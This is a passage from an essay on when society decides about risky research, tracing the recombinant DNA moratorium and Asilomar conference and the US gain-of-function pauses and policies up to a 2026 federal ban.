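Some critics conclude that society should decide in public, before investment builds up, and with refusal as a real option. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha point to Germany's debate on testing IVF embryos for genetic disease. In 2011, eleven members of the national ethics council recommended forbidding the procedure in all circumstances. The other thirteen would allow it under strict conditions, and parliament followed them. Jasanoff and Hurlbut later proposed a permanent forum for such debates, called a "global observatory". *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes it as an international network for gathering neglected views on gene editing. Other critics want an immediate prohibition, such as the proposed Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering.

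Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha want a permanent forum, which is a different remedy from an early ban. They want society to keep revisiting its decisions because people discover what they care about through experience. They note that Europeans won a right to have search results about them removed only after some 20 years of growing internet use. That sounds like an argument for waiting, although they want public debate to continue throughout.

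The obvious objection to an early ban is that lawmakers would be guessing about the technology's effects, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Callies suspects that only further research can show whether the effects of solar geoengineering count against using it. Lawmakers would also have to define what they are banning before anyone knows which version of the technology will matter. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because the science advanced beyond the bans' definitions.

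But objections on principle do not depend on predicting a technology's effects. An early decision therefore suits disputes about principle better than disputes about the size of a risk, though most of the technologies in question raise both.

### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree on five points, and past cases can help with each. Berg would count a decision on a narrower question as a decision, but Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha would not. A lot depends on whether another body with authority took up the questions the scientists left out. If one did, the scientists had only divided the work, but if none did, the ruling on safety became the whole decision.

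People also disagree about whether anyone can recognise a threshold. Devaraj and colleagues rely on barriers that everyone can see being crossed. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose work Andow discusses, thinks that slippery slopes have a grey zone, where people lose control at no identifiable point. In a field with such a grey zone, the chance to act might be gone before the threshold arrives.

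Collingridge saw small steps as a way to learn while committing little, but Lin fears that even the first step creates a lobby for larger ones. The most informative cases would be ones where researchers took several steps, got an unwelcome result and had to choose whether to stop.

A pause may also fail to bind people who never agreed to it. *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that CRISPR's ease of use made it more likely that someone on the fringes of science, with little attachment to its norms, would try it in human reproduction. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that a moratorium or conventional law would achieve its aims in this area, and prefer building consensus among the people involved. If they are right, an early ban has the same weakness as a postponed decision.

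Critics of deferral also expect limits set early to last longer, because no industry yet exists to oppose them. But a limit's survival is little evidence that it will last until someone has both the means and a reason to break it.

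## Recombinant DNA: whether scientists decided or narrowed the question

Berg thinks scientists handled recombinant DNA well, while Hurlbut thinks they mostly protected their right to govern themselves. The case is a good test of both views because it is well documented. The organisers taped the 1975 meeting, and Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church (a Harvard geneticist who entered the field around then) for her case study.

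### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan on a summer course. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists, found some were uneasy too, and postponed that part of the work.

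Two years later, one scientist's restraint was no longer enough. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made splicing DNA easy, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee, which the Academy asked Berg to lead. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA that can carry new genes) for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

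Berg's group met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter in July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists two types of experiment to suspend. Type 1 was building plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin gene or an antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or combinations of resistance unknown in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA, both of which can copy themselves. The group asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" a third type, adding animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses. Other work could continue. Grace reports that the group kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

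### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and about 90 came from the United States. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened by warning that if those present could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also said that they would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people.

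The scientists had little evidence to work with. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the people who had written one report to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. By Fredrickson's account, they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such findings. Still, some of the reassuring evidence was available in 1975, which slightly supports those who think the scientists should have known better.

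The participants were also poor judges of the risks of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Grace recounts that Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted he would probably have found reasons to dismiss his worries if they had threatened his own research.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits, because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to them in court if their work hurt someone, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing their rules. Berg told Grace that this session changed the outcome, because people who had seen no great problem now felt they had to recommend something. Fear of lawsuits and outside regulation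 probably made the rules stricter, and it also gave the scientists a reason to look more certain than they were.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it, so they planned to present it to the Academy as their own report without holding one. But Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting to vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg.

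The meeting was less united than the vote suggests. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen, and later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider everything and did not want to be "completely negative". The organisers kept editing the statement after the vote. Still, identifiable people made the decision on a known date. The day after the meeting ended, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

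The halt in experiments helped to produce a decision, because the scientists who most wanted to resume them had to come to the meeting and agree on terms. If the experiments had continued during the discussion, the same scientists could have gained by delaying.

### From yes or no to a scale

By February 1975 scientists had not clearly met either of the letter's conditions, better evaluation or adequate containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called the evaluation "extremely difficult", and the safer bacteria they hoped to use were still in development. So they gave different answers for different experiments, on the principle that containment should match estimated risk.

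The scientists described four levels of physical containment. At the lowest level, people wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the next, they may not draw liquid into a pipette by mouth, and they use safety cabinets for work that creates a spray. Moderate containment adds gloves and lower air pressure in the room, so that air flows in when a door opens. The highest level requires air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste.

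Biological containment was newer. Researchers would breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and use plasmids or viruses that could grow only in those bacteria. Physical and biological barriers multiply each other's effect. As an invented example, if one bacterium in a thousand escapes and one in a million can survive outside, only one in a billion does both, provided the barriers fail independently. A laboratory with weaker bacteria could therefore use less elaborate rooms.

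| Experiment | Request in July 1974 | Answer in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding new antibiotic resistance | Stop | Go ahead; for established human pathogens, only under moderate or high containment |
| Adding toxin genes | Stop | Stay stopped |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Stop | Go ahead under moderate containment, in most cases with weakened bacteria |
| Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Go ahead under moderate containment, with weakened bacteria |
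| Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate request | Stop |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that can make harmful products | No request | Stop |

The scientists answered the question posed in the letter one experiment at a time. They also added restrictions nobody had asked for in 1974. Most of the virus work remained on hold in practice because it required weakened bacteria that did not exist yet.

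One cautious dissenter, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, seems to have had some influence. He refused to sign his working group's report because it would have let most virus experiments start under existing safety rules, without the weakened bacteria. A day later, the group issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed biological containment for experiments that put viral DNA into bacteria.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so each experiment's place on the scale was partly a guess. Once every experiment has a level on such a scale, people argue about whether the level is right and seldom about whether anyone should do the work.

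### The guidelines and the city of Cambridge

The advisory committee spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed rules, and NIH held a public meeting on a draft in February 1976. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June, though the evidence had hardly improved. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson, one speaker quoted NIH's admission in the guidelines that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", but not known without data. NIH published a final study of the environmental effects in November 1977, more than a year after issuing the guidelines.

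NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding money, so companies were free to ignore them. According to Grace, companies followed them anyway, and more rigorously than most universities did.

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Distillations describes a packed room and a session that lasted until one in the morning. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had already asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". Two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. The halt lasted into early 1977. The board visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and listened to more than 100 hours of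 testimony. On its advice, Cambridge passed the first city law on recombinant DNA, which in effect made the NIH guidelines compulsory there.

The board's conclusion is the best evidence against the claim that the scientists' answer merely served their own interests. The residents had no careers at stake and could have recommended a refusal, yet they reached a conclusion similar to the scientists'. But scientists supplied most of what the board knew about the hazards, so its judgment was not fully independent. The board was also deciding only about laboratories in Cambridge, and a refusal there would probably have moved the work elsewhere. Vellucci pointed out at the hearing that everyone would live with the results wherever the research took place.

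Congress came close to taking over the decision. Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, proposed a bill to create a national commission of eleven people, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the bill, and in 1978 he withdrew his support for it.

### Tests of the danger

In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on *E. coli* and concluded that there was no serious danger of K-12 turning into a harmful gut microbe. Their conclusion came from a review rather than an experiment, and Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar working groups had already made similar calculations. Much of the change in opinion therefore came from the relevant experts taking time over a question that scientists had rushed at Asilomar in 1975.

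Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, designed a direct test of whether the precautions on recombinant DNA research were necessary. They would put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into weakened *E. coli*, give the bacteria to animals and see whether the animals became infected. They planned to work in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In May 1977, lawyers for an infant who lived nearby sued to stop them, arguing among other things that NIH's own guidelines prohibited the experiment. The case delayed the test until Judge Smith (1978), in *Mack v. Califano*, refused to block it. He found little chance of an escape, and noted that the bacteria would die outside the laboratory and that nobody had linked polyoma to human disease.

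Rowe and Martin's team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus at infecting mice. A thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect mice by injection, but mice that ate microgram amounts did not become infected. In the main experiment, mice that swallowed the altered bacteria did not become infected either. This was the most reassuring finding, because an accident would most likely put the bacteria in someone's gut.

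The historian Susan Wright, whose book on the subject is *Molecular Politics*, thinks the experiment was designed to reassure the public. Grist summarises her case and quotes the transcript of a planning meeting, where one scientist said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another said they were discussing "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that even the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some test animals, and other critics wrote to NIH and in *Nature* that the results pointed to a risk.

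Wright's evidence shows that politics affected the design, but it does not make the result worthless. The rules required weakened bacteria for risky work, so it was reasonable to test them. The result could show that this combination of virus and bacterium was unlikely to spread by mouth, but not that recombinant DNA was harmless in general.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH first loosened the guidelines substantially in December 1978. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the rules voluntary. NIH kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

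New evidence explains much of this. Besides Falmouth and the polyoma work, scientists had a growing record of uneventful research. In a letter he drafted in February 1978 but never published, Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. That record could rule out an epidemic, but not much else. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian quoted by Grace, points out that no surveillance programme monitored laboratory workers for infection by the organisms, although the Asilomar organisers had recommended regular health checks. A mild illness among technicians could have gone unnoticed.

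The weakened bacteria were also hardier than people believed. Scientists had disabled some strains by removing a gene needed to make an essential nutrient, so that the bacteria would starve outside the laboratory. Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later broke open wild *E. coli* beside these strains, and the disabled bacteria survived on the contents. Wild *E. coli* live in the same guts and sewers that an escaped strain would reach. One of the two barriers was therefore weaker than the 1975 scheme assumed, but this did little harm because the DNA was not dangerous.

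Habit may have played some part, since NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects by 1980 and they would have been hard to stop. The tumours in the polyoma tests came closest to bad news, but they did not prevent the relaxation. Critics never produced a clearly alarming result, so nobody can say how NIH would have responded to one.

Commercial interest explains the timing less well. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, went public in October 1980, after the two main relaxations. Commerce probably mattered more in Congress, since Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw that it could make money. Its influence on the committee is easier to see after 1980, when companies began submitting plans for large-scale production. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters writes that Fredrickson was pleased that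 the committee had helped prevent delays between laboratory and factory.

If anything, NIH was slow to respond to good news. Walters, who served on the committee, blames the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to relax them could look like a breach. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining about the pace. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

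### What the scientists left out

The organisers left out weapons because they felt they had no control over germ warfare. But one working group urged governments to agree a treaty banning altered microbes for military use. After the meeting, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the existing Biological Weapons Convention would forbid such work. A treaty was the right place to decide the question, but it did not stop Soviet weapons scientists from later using recombinant DNA.

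Baltimore told Grace that the scientists had felt unqualified to answer ethical questions about altering people on everyone else's behalf. Other bodies later took up some of these questions. In November 1982 a presidential commission published *Splicing Life*, which compared gene therapy with ordinary medical treatment and discussed who should oversee it. The NIH advisory committee then agreed to review each proposed trial, and wrote criteria for the reviews in 1984 and 1985. The first authorised experiment in patients followed in 1990, and the guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) include rules for human gene transfer. But the commission reported seven years after Asilomar, and two years after Cline had treated his patients without permission.

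Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the meeting an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say in the decision. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. In late 1978, at the health secretary's prompting, NIH enlarged the advisory committee to include more people from outside science, so the committee was already broader before the relaxation of 1980. In 1977 the MIT biologist Ethan Signer had raised on television the question of "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Nobody with national authority ever ruled on that. Congress could have, but it let its bills drop.

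Singer and Söll wrote in 1973 about hazards to laboratory workers and the public, and Berg's committee wrote in 1974 about the same kind of hazard. Neither had promised a decision on weapons, human engineering or democratic control, so leaving those subjects out did not redefine the question.

There is a better case that the organisers redefined the threshold, because they let some suspended experiments restart before anyone had properly evaluated the hazards or finished building the safer bacteria. But they did so openly, and kept the most worrying work on hold or behind stronger barriers. The letter had also called the meeting to discuss "appropriate ways to deal with" the hazards, which leaves room for an answer that varied with the risk.

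It is less certain that the scientists could have said no to the whole field. They did forbid some experiments, but a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science, and many wanted to get back to work. Grace doubts that a moderate suspicion of danger would have overcome those pressures. She also doubts that the precautions would have been enough against an extreme threat. If a microbe that could destroy civilisation escaped about once a month, halving the escape rate would delay the disaster by only about a month.

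The outcome is *taken* because identifiable people decided the safety question they had postponed. They did so within eight months of publishing the letter, and a public body then turned their answer into rules.

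## Gain-of-function research: whether anyone could say a threshold had been reached

At Asilomar, scientists could describe the worrying experiments by their ingredients, such as a toxin gene or tumour-virus DNA. Gain-of-function research is harder to sort in advance because the danger lies in the result, such as a virus that spreads more easily, and nobody knows the result for certain until someone has done the work. In January 2012, Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* opened with the question of whether some research is too dangerous to do. The US government first explicitly answered yes in July 2026. By then, scientists and officials had held back some of this work, or its publication, four times.

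| What they held back | Condition for going ahead | Who judged | Did they say which experiments nobody should do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of two bird-flu papers, 2011–12 | None set in advance | An advisory board, then the journals | No, the experiments were already finished |
| Work on transmissible bird flu, 2012–13 | 60 days, later replaced by national rules | The researchers who had stopped | No |
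| New federal funding for some flu, SARS and MERS work, 2014–17 | A new federal policy | The White House and the health department | Only in principle |
| Federally funded work flagged as possibly dangerous, 2025 onwards | Agency guidance and a new review body | The White House and the funding agencies | Yes, by type of result, for federal money only |

### The two bird-flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each prepared a paper on altered H5N1 bird-flu viruses that could spread among ferrets. Flu viruses that do so often spread among people too. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it kills up to 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by the Federation of American Scientists.

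The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In late March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, its members reversed that advice, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

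The board had some new information. The authors had explained their findings more fully, and officials had found no workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. But the board had never said what evidence would change its mind, so outsiders could not check whether the new information met any standard.

It was also too late for the board to decide whether anyone should do the experiments. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar, told Popular Science that physical risks are much easier to prevent than risks from knowledge, and that the only certain protection is not to spread the knowledge. Even if the board had kept to its first recommendation, it would have restricted only two papers, and other laboratories could still have started such experiments.

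### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012, while the board still opposed full publication, 40 leading flu researchers from North America, Europe and Asia, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work on transmissible H5N1. Unlike Berg's 1974 letter, the announcement set an end date, but the 60 days passed without agreement and the researchers extended the pause without setting a new one. They ended it in January 2013 for countries whose governments had settled their rules.

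The deadline had little effect because the researchers had not said what anyone needed to decide by then. They seem to have had little doubt that the work should resume. In their letter, they assured the public that the experiments had taken place in "secure containment facilities", and Popular Science reported that most researchers thought the work had to continue after the pause. The Federation of American Scientists says the main purpose of the pause was to discuss risks and benefits, but adds that another important aim was to win public acceptance for continued research.

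The scientists' letter also left out deliberate misuse, the advisory board's main reason for holding back the papers, and dealt with laboratory procedures. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had adopted the Asilomar rules in 1975, worked on the same question and again settled on a level of containment. It recommended that laboratories offer staff a licensed H5N1 vaccine, store samples of their blood, have them work in pairs and keep them away from susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus. It declined to restrict the work to laboratories at the highest containment level because few in the world would qualify and the research would slow down.

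American researchers had to wait longer than the others because the health department was still writing a framework for deciding which H5N1 projects to fund. It issued the framework in February 2013. One of the seven criteria was that the virus a project might create could also evolve naturally. Reviewers therefore had to estimate which viruses could evolve naturally as well as what the experiment might produce.

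### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and government workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Both incidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories were reliable, though neither involved gain-of-function research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists called for limits on experiments that might create pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risk.

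On 17 October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for studies that people could "reasonably anticipate" would make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. The halt would last until the government adopted a new policy, after a risk assessment and public discussion, but no particular finding about the risk would end the halt or make it permanent.

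The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the director of NIH. Its terms allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH exempted ten of the projects, five on flu and five on MERS, and these restarted before the government had finished its policy. The exemptions may have been sensible, since MERS was killing people and researchers needed ways to test treatments. But they also suggest that the original definition covered much work that officials did not want to stop.

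NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for the risk assessment, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon compared altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled, and found that only a few kinds of alteration would add much to the risk of a pandemic. It could say much less about the absolute risk, partly because there was little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Its findings could help officials rank experiments, but officials would still have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

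In May 2016, the advisory board concluded that some studies should not be conducted because their potential benefits do not justify the risks. This was the nearest anyone had come to answering the question from 2012. But the board recommended that officials judge proposals one at a time instead of listing forbidden experiments.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes its replacement as an extra layer of review before the final funding decision. A health department panel would review projects that NIH referred to it and that were reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness.

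By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Outsiders could not tell whether there was very little dangerous work or funding staff were referring very little of it, because the staff first screened proposals in private and the panel did not publish its members' names. The government had met its condition for ending the pause, but it had left reviewers who saw few proposals to decide which experiments to forbid.

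### Judging a result before anyone has it

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" makes the threshold depend on a forecast. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is the reason for doing the experiment (report available in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). However careful they are, reviewers will approve some studies that turn out to be dangerous and block others that would have been harmless.

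NIH's dispute with its critics over bat coronavirus research shows how much depends on the forecast. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had used an NIH grant to support research in Wuhan. NIH decided the work fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice in one study had become sicker with an altered virus than with the original, and called this result unexpected. It also said the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. Critics thought the result itself made this gain-of-function research. Under NIH's reading, an unexpected result could not count, because the definition depended on what people had expected beforehand.

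By Devaraj and colleagues' standard, this is a poor barrier. It carries moral weight, but people can tell that a researcher has crossed it only afterwards, and sometimes not at all.

Regulators could instead use a list of pathogens, which anyone can check before the work begins. But a list covers a lot of routine research on the named organisms and misses dangerous work on anything else. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the 2026 policy as a move away from list-based frameworks and towards judging the possible consequences. This approach covers more of the dangerous research, but it depends even more on forecasting those consequences.

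The most likely result also does not settle whether an experiment is acceptable. In an invented example, a study has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a virus that would kill a million people if it escaped, and that virus would have a one in 100 chance of escaping. The expected toll is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 deaths. An ethics board would be unlikely to accept that toll for an ordinary study, yet most experts would say they did not anticipate the dangerous virus.

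### From the 2024 policy to the suspensions of 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that merged the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. NIH expected researchers to assess their own work when they proposed it and throughout the project, and to bring in a review group at their institution if they thought the policy might cover the work. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it.

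The order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July, more than ten months late. A second deadline, for a strategy on research without federal funding, fell in November 2025. In a footnote, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) leaves that subject for a working group to explore and notes that stopping all such work would need new legislation.

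Meanwhile, NIH had to decide which of its current projects were dangerous. Its notice of 18 June 2025 used a short definition based on harm and ease of transmission, which is quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Researchers had until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied with the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

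NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. *Science* reported, in an article carried by Huxiu, that scientists do not usually expect the tuberculosis bacterium to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not use a pathogen directly. In the worked example, a default of "stop" did little harm because failing to decide forfeited only the benefit of safe work. But if the tuberculosis projects were as safe as the critics think, NIH gave up useful research on a major disease for very little protection.

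The 40 projects did not restart when the new policy came out. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH announced that the projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The suspension will end once the agencies have issued guidance and the new review body exists. NIH can then process the flagged projects, without any guarantee of approval. By December 2026 the suspension had lasted more than a year, longer than the voluntary pause of 2012.

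### Whether implementation began on time

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the government planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026. Officials had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. Those periods ended on 18 October and 17 November if counted from the date on the policy, or on 26 October and 25 November if counted from its release.

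Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, included entries up to 16 November, a day before the earlier deadline. It still placed the policy under future changes, described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. This gives no sign that the agencies had started early, but it does not show that they missed the deadline.

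A missed deadline would also be hard to prove. One passage of the policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, which ends in late November, and another gives them 180, which ends in January 2027. Officials who missed the first date could point to the second. The 40 projects stay stopped by default until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review body.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

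The policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has to meet two tests. The first is that the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful (a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms);
- disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
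- making it more stable, or better able to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The second test is whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or heavy losses in farming.

Research that only might meet these tests counts as "potential" gain-of-function work. A federal agency can fund it after the new body has reviewed it and the researchers have changed the experiment to keep it within the rules. Officials define "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, and exclude results that are possible but highly unlikely. They do not define "substantial risk", the test for banning a study rather than reviewing it, so a study with a one in 20 chance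 of a forbidden result could be treated either way.

The word "achieves" closes the gap that the Wuhan dispute exposed. If a study appears to have produced one of the results, the lead researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours, regardless of what anyone expected. This improves on a threshold that depends entirely on forecasts, but the organism already exists by then, so the rule can only limit further work.

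The restrictions also depend on federal funding. Institutions that take federal funds must report relevant work even when it is funded from other sources, but the government only encourages wholly private laboratories to adopt similar oversight. Purely computational studies, including the design of new agents, are outside the ban unless they involve a country or organisation of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI meet.

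### Too vague and too broad

Critics say the policy could be too strict or too lenient. The American Society for Microbiology objected, in a public statement quoted by CIDRAP, that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that stopping them would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports the same fear about future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said officials might apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His remark appears in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which reprints the opening of the *Science* report.

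These complaints are compatible. The seven results are broad, since much ordinary microbiology changes which hosts an organism infects or how well it survives. The second test, which is supposed to remove the harmless cases, is vague. Officials added a footnote saying reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A ban on research that "should not be undertaken" in "any circumstance" therefore includes a judgment about harms and benefits.

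Vagueness is more damaging when the penalties are severe. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result could lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Someone choosing between two projects might reasonably avoid the doubtful one, even if reviewers would have approved it. Gronvall thinks this is deliberate, and that the government wants to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The suspension of tuberculosis studies is some evidence for her view, though it could equally have happened because officials applied a poor definition in a hurry.

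The government argues that the old system was worse. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal health preparedness office, argues that one clear standard has replaced several complex and subjective policies, and that researchers, institutions and agencies are all accountable for applying it. It adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic research and does not prohibit the development of essential medicines. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work.

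There is a stronger case that the new policy makes review more independent than that it adds clarity. Under the 2017 framework, projects reached the panel only if funding staff referred them. The new body will receive researchers' declarations about work that might be covered, and can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. It must also publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. That should make it easier to see whether dangerous work is rare or people are failing to refer it. Still, the funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes recommendations to them.

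### A late answer or a new decision

There is a good argument that the government has now made the decision it postponed in 2014. Bhattacharya describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. An identifiable office approved it on a known date, and it rests on the principle that some work should not be done at all. The advisory board had accepted that principle in 2016, but the 2017 framework turned it into case-by-case review.

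Political commitments seem to explain the timing better than a threshold does. No threshold from 2014 was reached in 2025, and no new risk assessment preceded the order. The policy largely keeps the order's wording, according to *Science*, so officials had settled the main categories before the 14 months of work that followed. Bhattacharya presented the policy as keeping a pledge from his confirmation hearing, and HHS's *Joint Statement on the United States Government Policy* presents it as fulfilling a commitment by the president.

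The pandemic changed the politics of gain-of-function research, but it is less clear how much it changed the evidence about the risk. Some people believe the virus came from altered material in a laboratory, and others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If it came from such research, the ban is a response to a pandemic that the research caused. If it came from animals, the pandemic still showed how much harm a new respiratory virus can do, but gave little information about how often research produces one.

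A political decision is not necessarily bad. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha object to experts settling such questions among themselves, and here an elected president overrode the experts. But the next president can easily reverse such an order, and the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

The outcome is *redefined*, because officials' own advisers told them that some studies should never go ahead, and officials responded with a procedure for reviewing proposals. Someone who reads the terms of the 2014 pause literally could call it *taken*, because the government promised a new policy and adopted one. The 2026 ban returns to the wider question of whether some studies should never go ahead, but only for federally funded research, and it is a new decision with a new cause. The ban's meaning will remain uncertain until the review body has ruled on actual experiments,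 starting with the 40 that NIH stopped in 2025.

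## Geoengineering: whether small experiments commit society to large ones
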